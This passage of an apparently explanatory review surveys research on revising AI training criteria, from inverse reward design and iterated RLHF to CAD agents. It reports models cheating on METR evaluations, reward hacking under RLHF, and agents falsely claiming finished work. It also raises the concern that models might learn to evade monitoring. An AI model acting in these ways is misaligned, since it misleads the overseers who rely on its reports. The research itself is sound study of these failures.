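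Each treatment makes an assumption about what the agent could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed, but an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equal to working it out. Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. In METR's case, discarding runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

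METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model cheated, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if later models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low detected rate can mean that a model rarely cheats or that monitoring misses the cheating. METR says an outside evaluation before release cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

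## How can feedback be used to revise the criterion?

Finding a failure doesn't settle what the new criterion should be. If an auditor shows that behaviour a scores higher than b although b is better, any criterion that ranks b above a fits the finding, and there may be thousands. For the health-care tool, at least three other labels would each have reduced the bias. Choosing a good replacement requires more information than one failure provides, and recalibration methods differ mainly in where they get it.

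### Replacing the criterion at intervals

The simplest method is to let the system optimise for a while, look at the result, and then give it a new criterion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this helps. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. The agent's criterion includes only J of these attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

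One example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but names only two of the four. Whichever two the designer names, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute the criterion leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value, because the agent could have used anything left there to raise an attribute the criterion includes. Endlessly optimising any fixed criterion drives utility below any given level, however good the optimiser is, if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one of the omitted attributes must be able to fall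 far enough.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition. Let C measure resource use. The *sensitivity* of attribute i is (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. The condition holds if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and each additional unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

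For a case with three attributes, let a feed have revenue a, diversity b and well-being c, with a + b + c ≤ 6 and

U = −(2^(−a) + 2^(−b) + 2^(−c)).

Each attribute's shortfall halves with every extra unit. The best feasible state has 2 units of each attribute and a total shortfall of 0.75. Suppose the feed starts with no revenue, 2 units of diversity and 4 of well-being. The criterion includes only revenue, and the agent increases it by taking units equally from the other two.

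| Units moved to revenue | Revenue | Diversity | Well-being | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 12 | −4 | −2 | 20 |

The feed improves until about 1.8 units have moved, is back where it started after 4, and then gets worse without limit. (If no attribute could fall below zero, the agent would stop at 6 units of revenue and nothing else. The shortfall would be 2.02, which is worse than at the start but no catastrophe.)

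Now suppose the person looks at the feed after 2 units have moved. Diversity has become the most sensitive attribute, so the person names it instead of revenue. After the agent moves 1 unit to diversity, the shortfall is 0.78. If the person then names revenue again and the agent moves another half unit to it, the shortfall falls to 0.76, almost the lowest possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works more generally. If the criterion names the J most sensitive attributes, then any small enough change that raises the criterion also raises true utility. The person can keep revising the criterion, with a guaranteed gain each time, until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

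The guarantee depends on several assumptions. U and C must be smooth, with U concave and C convex. The agent must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up no more of an attribute than it needs to. An inefficient agent could destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. The agent must change the world slowly compared with the interval between revisions. In the example, a person who came back after 5 units instead of 2 would find the feed worse than at the start. Finally, the agent must not obstruct the revision. Work on assistance games and the off-switch game studies this problem.

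Even with all this, the process can stall. If the agent had taken its first unit entirely from diversity, revenue and diversity would both stand at 1 and well-being at 4. A criterion that names only one attribute then cannot guarantee any further gain, because the agent might take from the other low one, even though the shortfall is still 1.06. If the agent could hold every unnamed attribute constant, the person could name the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive each time, and utility would converge to its maximum. But it is hard for an agent to hold the other attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

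This kind of feedback requires the person to see the current state of the world and know which of its attributes matter most, including those outside the criterion. They must do this at every interval, and more often as the agent gets faster. An attribute that is hard to measure can still guide the revisions, but only if somebody notices that it is declining, however frequent the revisions are. For example, a hospital that reviewed its use of cost as a label every month would have kept it until someone compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

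### Treating the stated criterion as evidence

Revising the criterion after a failure is a poor plan if the first failure could be a disaster. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The main assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

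Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. The designer writes the weights w̃ for a training environment M. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the robot collects in M when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour is if w is what the designer really wants. β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the written weights carry no information, and at high β they are almost certainly among the best the designer could have chosen for M. Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of exp(β w·φ) over all the reward functions the designer might have written, where φ is what the robot would collect under each. Dividing by Z(w) compares the written weights with those alternatives. Otherwise, weights that value every behaviour highly would seem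 the most probable. P(w) is the prior probability of w, before anyone has seen what the designer wrote.

Suppose a robot can reach its target over 6 cells of dirt or 3 cells of grass. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1. The designer can set the grass penalty to 1 or 3 per cell and chooses 3, so the robot takes the dirt route. If the true grass penalty is 3, the dirt route has a total reward of −6 and the grass route −9. With β = 1, the designer would then choose 3 with probability e^(−6)/(e^(−6) + e^(−9)), or 95%. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route has a total reward of −3, and the probability of choosing 3 is 5%. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely should now assign a 95% probability to the true penalty being 3.

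Later the robot encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The written function gives it −1, the same as dirt. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to two possible true values, −11 and +9. The training environment contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same there whatever value the designer had given lava. The weight of lava therefore cancels out of the formula, and the odds stay even. The robot can take a short route over 3 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, or a detour over 8 cells of dirt.

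| How the robot plans | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the written weights | −4 | −8 | Lava |
| By the average of the possible weights | −4 | −8 | Lava |
| By the worst of the possible weights | −14 | −8 | Detour |

A robot that plans using average weights acts as if it were certain of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan that does best under the worst weights in a sample from the posterior. This also makes the robot miss unexpected gains. If lava were really worth +9, the short route would be worth 6, but the robot would still take the detour. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. If all the features are zero for one action, that action is worth zero under any weights, and the robot picks it unless another action is worth more than zero under every sampled set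 of weights.

The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that followed the written weights, even when the robots had no lava feature and only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as target. In another version, two sensors agreed in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one of them. The cautious robot went to the target on which both agreed. The researchers generated the written weights themselves, so these experiments don't show how well the assumption fits real designers.

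With this method, people supply only the criterion and a description of the environment they wrote it for. However, the robot needs a lot of computation to work out the best behaviour under many possible reward functions, and it passes up some opportunities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's work easier still by letting them write a separate reward function for each environment instead of finding one that suits them all. The method then combines these functions as independent pieces of evidence.

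The inference fails if no candidate comes close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of these values is unlikely to capture how good each terrain is. Their model of the designer also leaves out systematic mistakes. The inference would not have helped with the health-care tool, whose label worked badly even on the patients used to develop it. Under the formula, the choice of cost as the label would have been evidence that the makers more or less wanted to pass over sick people with small bills.

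### Asking the designer to compare criteria

A finished reward function shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training, but it reveals little about how they rank the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is tuning an assistant that buys flights. She penalises price, sees it choose a flight with a stop, adds a penalty for stops, and is satisfied when it picks a $7 non-stop flight. She also dislikes overnight flights, but forgets to penalise them because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The next time it buys a ticket, it gets her a cheap overnight flight.

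Their method asks Alice to choose between two candidate reward functions, both of which ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the second reveals that she dislikes flying at night. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also stresses this use of suboptimal behaviour. When a perfectly consistent designer picks the best of 5 candidates, there are 5 possible answers, whereas pairwise comparisons can reveal which of the 120 possible rankings the designer holds.

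The algorithm picks the question with the greatest expected information about the true reward r,

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answer the algorithm cannot predict. The second rules out questions that are unpredictable only because Alice herself would be guessing. Another type of question fixes most of the weights and lets her set one or a few of the others, for instance with sliders.

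In tests with 20 questions each, the algorithm learned in one training environment, and the researchers then measured its choices in 100 others. Even randomly chosen small questions gave better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen ones did better still. But a program answered in Alice's place, and the algorithm knew its error rate. Real people may find it hard to say which of two bad behaviours is worse, and Mindermann and colleagues call for studies with real designers.

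This method takes more human time than inverse reward design because the designer has to answer a series of questions. It also provides no information about features missing from the training environment. Alice's flights included overnight ones, but if no training map contains lava, comparing reward functions on those maps will not show what the designer thinks of it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), mentioned in the discussion of proxies, also starts with a reward function written by a person and uses feedback to correct it.

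### Searching for situations that expose the criterion

Feedback can cover lava only if the designer sees a case that includes it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, point out that engineers already revise reward functions whenever a test or an accident reveals a case where the function fails. Their algorithm tries to find such cases during development, in the following steps.

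1. The designer writes a reward function that works in a few environments.
2. The algorithm uses inverse reward design to estimate which true rewards are plausible.
3. It searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's response should reduce this uncertainty most.
4. The designer watches the system's behaviour there and revises the reward function, and the process repeats.

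The best test is one where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. In the lava example, a map with lava across the short route distinguishes the two hypotheses, and the designer's response provides up to 1 bit of information. Another map that tests grass provides at most 0.28 bits, because the robot is already 95% sure about grass.

He and Dragan tested their algorithm for choosing environments on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. The car's reward had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. They compared the algorithm with choosing environments at random and choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the algorithm led to better driving in new environments than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments it chose looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the car crashed with only two other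 vehicles present. Crowded roads were often less informative because earlier revisions had already fixed the problems they revealed.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations of seven rules against things such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the algorithm had chosen the environments. In several of the cases that experts rated worst, though, the car broke none of the rules but, for example, narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for rule violations, which is common in industry, would have overlooked these cases, so the method is valuable partly because a person looks at the behaviour.

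The study is small, and the experts worked where the method was invented. The method also demands a lot from the designer, who must produce a new reward function each time rather than just give a verdict. It requires heavy computation too, since weighing 1,000 possible rewards against 100 environments means solving 100,000 planning problems per round. This was feasible for a simple car in a simulator where the planner could solve many problems at once, but He and Dragan leave open how to do it efficiently for systems that need reinforcement learning.

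The search can only propose environments from the collection, so it cannot suggest lava or a pedestrian carrying a mattress if nobody has modelled them. He and Dragan assume that the collection covers everything the system will meet in use, and say that building realistic collections is an open problem. The designer can add a missing feature halfway through, and the algorithm then reinterprets all the earlier reward functions, but someone first has to notice that the feature is missing.

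### Learning what one wants by grading outputs

Inverse reward design and its successors assume that the designer has a fixed objective and only has trouble writing it down. People who evaluate language models often don't have a fixed objective yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, used a tool called EvalGen to check a model's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

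EvalGen suggests criteria, and the user edits them. For each criterion, the tool writes several versions of an automatic check, some as code and some as instructions for a language-model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that agree best with these marks. It measures agreement by coverage (the share of bad outputs that the checks reject) and false failure rate (the share of good outputs that they reject).

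Grading outputs changed the criteria the practitioners were using to grade, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another could not decide whether the model should be allowed to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

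Drift makes early feedback misleading. Suppose someone grades 20 outputs, 6 of which contain one entity that isn't a proper noun. They mark the first three of these as bad, change their mind, and mark the last three as good. If a strict check and a lenient one both match the grades on the other 14 outputs, each matches 17 of the 20 grades. The tool therefore can't use the grades to choose between the checks, even though the person now prefers the lenient one. The remedy is to regrade the early outputs, as several participants did. One participant made the problem worse by marking outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

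People can also want different things under the same description. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One thought that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another objected only to the # sign. Both received the same check, which looked for the sign. More grading could not have satisfied the first participant, because every version of the check was based on the same misreading. At the end, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the checks matched their grades. Four answered above the midpoint, four below it and one on it.

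Nine volunteers on one small task cannot show how common drift is, and they had at most 40 minutes, so some of the drift may come from getting used to an unfamiliar task. But the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a much larger project, also turned out to need revision once people studied how a model failed them.

Grading an output with a thumbs-up takes seconds, but it reveals only the failures that turn up in the sample. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. If a type of failure occurs in 1% of outputs, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none. Graders also miss failures they cannot judge. Several participants didn't trust their own grades on things like word count, which a line of code can check, and graders would also miss the false claims of success described earlier.

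Revising a criterion may also make it worse. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised that it had always been too strict, or they may have grown used to a mediocre model. Shankar and colleagues describe them as fitting the criteria to the model's behaviour, which is consistent with both explanations. To find out, researchers could have the same people grade outputs from a better model and see whether they tighten the rule again.

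### Trial and error by experts

Criteria drift might suggest that people could revise a criterion well if they knew exactly what they wanted. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people trained in reinforcement learning on a task with a precise goal, which was for an agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

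Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function, with one number for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They could have used the goal itself as the reward, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it, but 97% wrote something more elaborate. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one that was wrong, meaning that the best policy under it did worse at the real task in at least some layouts. The share of submissions that were right was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

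The usual mistake was to rank the four conditions from best to worst and assign rewards to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The ranking looks reasonable, but the agent maximises its total reward over time, and under these rewards its best policy is never to eat. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water and the agent is lucky enough to arrive before it gets thirsty. It earns 0.3 on each step there, 1 on each of about 10 steps of eating, and about −1 on each step back, which totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns at least 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up.

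Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their reward functions to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 experts who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that gave a standard algorithm about 28 steps without hunger per episode, and submitted one that gave it less than one.

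The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. An earlier function counted as clearly better if it gained 4 steps out of 200 with any of three algorithms. Participants could also win a bonus based on how well their reward function performed with their own algorithm and settings, so they had little reason to care whether it worked with others. The computational results are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the learner did at the real task. When they changed how much the learner discounted future rewards, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order).

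In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The feedback in this method is the result of a training run, which takes minutes on a toy problem and far longer on a large model. A good result may come from a sound criterion or from a flawed one that suits the particular learner, and the designer cannot tell which from the result alone. The flaw may then appear only when someone changes the algorithm or trains it better.

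Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice. One definition states the task and is used to judge the results, and the other is a training aid that engineers may adjust freely. They can then revise the training reward without changing the standard used to judge those revisions. This approach requires a trustworthy statement of the task. The researchers had one in the grid experiment because they had made up the task, but they acknowledge that writing one is often a hard problem in itself.

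## What does repeated revision achieve in experiments?

To tell whether a series of revisions helps, researchers need a standard that stays fixed while the criterion changes. Experiments have used a large reward model, a set of benchmarks, the exact geometry of a machine part, or the behaviour of a product's users. The value of the results depends largely on how good that standard is.

### Four rounds of RLHF

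Ordinary RLHF collects comparisons only once, before training changes the answers that the reward model has to score. *Iterated RLHF* repeats the process, so each new reward model learns from the latest answers. Companies use it widely, but its effect on overoptimisation was unclear until *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested it systematically. Each round has five steps.

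1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers either combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds or use only the new ones.
4. They train a new reward model on these data, always from the same base model, and may merge it with earlier reward models.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it to score well, with a KL penalty. The result is the current policy for the next round.

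Gans's three answers show why fresh samples can help. Before training, the third answer, which scores best but is the least acceptable, makes up 2% of outputs, and only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs would compare it with the good first answer. After training at β = 0.005, it makes up 69% of outputs, and about 430 of 1,000 pairs would make that comparison. A judge who cares only about acceptability would then provide plenty of evidence against the third answer. But if the policy produces only the third answer, every pair compares that answer with itself, and the new data contain no information about the first.

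Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four seeds. They varied three design choices.

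| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | Only the latest; all rounds pooled; a sample from every round that keeps the total constant |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model; the average or the lowest of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The base policy; the previous round's final policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies |

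With pooled comparisons and a restart from the base policy, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round. The best gold score at a given KL also rose, but gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, gold scores turned negative for policies more than about 200 nats from the base. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base kept positive gold scores at that distance, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on.

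The KL penalty in these runs was very weak (at β = 0.0001, a distance of 200 nats reduces the reward by only 0.02), so the policy could drift far enough to collapse. Stopping the first round early would have avoided much of the damage, so comparisons between rounds at high KL overstate how much repetition would help a careful developer. The gains at moderate KL are more informative.

Pooling all comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had trained on four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of its advantage must come from quantity. Using only the latest comparisons, which keeps the number constant, also improved greatly on the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore seem to help in themselves, although this was the configuration with four seeds. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the base policy would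 show how much of the gain requires repetition, but Wolf and colleagues did not report one.

Merging reward models brought little benefit with the 70-million-parameter models. With the larger models, optimising the average or lowest score came close to the results of pooled data by the fourth round.

Restarting the policy from the base in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had made their outputs less varied, which leaves training with fewer better answers to reinforce. Restarted policies improved with every round when the comparisons were handled in the same way. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

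A better criterion may therefore fail to repair a system that has already exploited the old one. Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far the policy can improve.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and more rounds are not guaranteed to remove it. The loop would settle if retraining the reward model after a policy had optimised against it left the reward model unchanged. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In Gans's example, lowering the third answer's score by 0.03 would switch a fully optimised policy from always giving the third answer to always giving the first.

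### What a simulated judge leaves untested

In these experiments, the gold model both labels the comparisons and defines the true reward, so its labels are correct by definition. The loop only has to correct the errors of the smaller reward models, which were trained on too little data or the wrong kind of answer.

Human judges can find a wrong answer persuasive, judge an agent by an incomplete log, or change their standards as they grade. More rounds with such judges could repeat the same errors. The gold model also makes errors. If a policy learned to exploit one of them, the gold score would rise and the experiment would record an improvement.

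The experiments also leave out cost and delay. A model can label thousands of answers in an afternoon, far more than a clinical psychologist could, and a failure may take months to show. The policy is also small, with 410 million parameters. Overoptimisation looked similar for larger policies in Gao and colleagues' tests, but a policy this small probably cannot find every loophole that a current model could.

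Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF under favourable conditions. Their results are good evidence that it can correct errors caused by unfamiliar answers, but they provide no evidence about errors in the judge's own preferences.

### Revising the reward during training

Iterated RLHF corrects the reward model only between training runs, when the policy may already have gone wrong. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize that corrects the reward while training continues. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list, and the policy receives

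reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

Penalties leave the list when none of the sampled answers triggers them any more.

The researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks that are hard to score automatically: replying to a patient as a clinical counsellor and writing short stories. The counselling task used a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. They measured progress with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

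| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One such reply or story is harmless, so a rater comparing only one pair of answers would have no reason to object. The penalty writer reads many outputs together, which makes the failure visible.

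GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling conversations, so its scores are not a fully independent test of the penalties and may reflect the same preferences. A second judge, Kimi K3, also recorded a decline under the reward model alone, from 3.85 to 3.54. The largest gain in counselling was in natural, unformulaic language, at 1.14 points averaged over the late checkpoints, whereas clinical accuracy gained only 0.19. Penalties seem to have worked best on the stylistic habits they described most directly. Even with penalties, the scores fell somewhat from their peak.

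Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model. They paired good answers from the counselling run that triggered no penalty with answers from the same run that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new policy on the new reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the habits that Dynalize found this time were mostly different. The reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so this test did not reveal that either version could be exploited.

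Different feedback may explain why this result seems to contradict the gains from iterated RLHF. Wolf and colleagues asked the judge for new preferences on the latest answers in every round, whereas Baldo and colleagues asked no psychologists for new judgements and retrained only once. The answers they treated as good had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so its other errors could pass into the new one. Their experiment shows that correcting a list of known exploits does not prevent others, but it did not test what several rounds of new expert judgement would achieve.

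*CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video. Fine-tuning a video generator against a fixed reward model had led to reward hacking, and the paper describes a method that instead continually refits a reward model on the generator's current samples.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Four rounds of revision are few compared with the number a company carries out over the life of a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected recent conversations, had annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, retrained its reward models, and trained the next chat model. After the public launch in July 2024, it compared each new version with the previous one in a seven-day experiment on randomly chosen users.

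Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased both the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much users engaged with them). Version 14, for instance, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The share of instructions the model followed also rose over the project, from 59.2% to 84.8%.

The exception was version 12, which hardly changed breadth (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, a higher rate than for any successful version, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% or a large gap between the two rates as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits and increased engagement again. One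 failure and three successes are weak evidence for a precise threshold, but it is sensible to treat a disagreement between the two rates as a warning.

Meta's reward models overstated progress from early on. Before launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model put the rate at 53.6% to 57.6%.

The long series of experiments shows that a company can keep revising a criterion for more than a year and still make measurable gains. But Meta measured engagement, while the paper describes the conversations as meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being. A character that keeps lonely people typing late into the night could raise engagement without improving their well-being, and this would count as a success in the seven-day experiments.

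### Checking the work before claiming it is done

An agent can also use feedback to revise its own work within a task. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked language models to design machine parts, such as flanges and brackets, by writing computer-aided design (CAD) code. Software can measure such parts exactly, so the researchers could check every claim of completion without a human or AI judge. They wrote 13 tasks with 122 checks, such as the depth of a bore or the position of bolt holes. Four models attempted each task three times, giving 156 attempts under each set of rules.

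In the simplest version, the agent had a single attempt and received no measurements. It claimed to be done in 153 of the 156 attempts. Twenty-two attempts were silent failures, which the researchers define as cases where the agent produces a valid solid and claims to be done, but the part fails at least one check.

In the second version, a program ran the code and returned the part's dimensions, volume and other measurements, but not the target values or whether the part had passed. The agent could revise its code, but the program accepted a claim of completion only after the agent had seen measurements of its final design. Success rose from 64.1% to 77.6%, and silent failures fell to 5.

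To find out how much of this came from the rule, Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same measurements available but an older, looser rule. This rule let an agent submit new code and declare it finished in the same message, which ended the task before the agent saw any measurements of that code.

| Rules for the agent | Success | Correct among claimed completions | Silent failures |
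|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 64.1% | 64.1% | 22 of 156 |
| Measurements available, looser rule | 64.1% | 67.6% | 14 of 156 |
| Measurements required before a claim | 77.6% | 96.0% | 5 of 156 |
| Separate planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 95.5% | 4 of 156 |

Offering feedback alone did not change the success rate. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the way to close the gap between parts that look right and parts that are right is discipline when claiming a part is right, rather than iteration itself.

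The evidence supports most of this. The improvement in the accuracy of claims, from 67.6% to 96.0%, is far too large to attribute to chance. The difference in silent failures between the two rules is borderline on its own (p = 0.056), and one of the four models did slightly worse under the strict rule. Two of the models also ran under the looser rule three months later than under the strict one.

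However, the strict rule also leads to more iteration. An agent whose claim is refused has to take another turn, with the measurements available, and can use it to fix the part. A check without a chance to revise could have turned silent failures into admitted ones, but it couldn't have raised the success rate. It is fairer to conclude that iteration helps when agents cannot skip the check.

The rule also made agents stop without claiming success more often, in 30 attempts instead of 3. This is an improvement for an engineer, who can look at those 30 parts instead of all 156. The separate checker was stricter still, keeping silent failures to 4 but withholding approval from 11 correct parts.

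An agent can see a measurement and still fail to act on it. In one attempt under the strict rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of the required 30 mm. In its final reply, the model noted that the bore was half the required length, then declared the part done.

The researchers also had to revise their own success criterion. After a review of the checks, they added stricter ones and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen attempts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The regrading revealed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection.

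A mechanical engineer among the authors then graded 81 parts without seeing the verdicts, and most of the disagreements came from one L-shaped bracket. He read its description as calling for a base 48 mm deep, while the checks required 40 mm. With that task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144. The dispute over the bracket was about what the specification meant, so better measurement could not have settled it.

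This method depends on an exact measuring instrument, which most tasks lack. Good counselling, for example, has no equivalent measurement. The method also uses about 13 times as many input tokens per attempt and twice as many output tokens, though this extra computation is modest for a metal part.

### Ten failures named in advance

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would correct other models. The study, from the AI company Anthropic, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, and obeying instructions hidden in data. The researchers had defined each failure beforehand and chosen three to five benchmarks to measure it.

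For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores, and tried again. A method's result on one benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieved,

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

and its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

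The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

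Using several benchmarks was important because improvements from optimising only one did not carry over to other tests. A habit that raises several different scores is more likely to be the one people want, because a single benchmark can reward a habit specific to its format. The agents revised the training methods freely but could not change the benchmarks. Booth and colleagues also recommend this separation.

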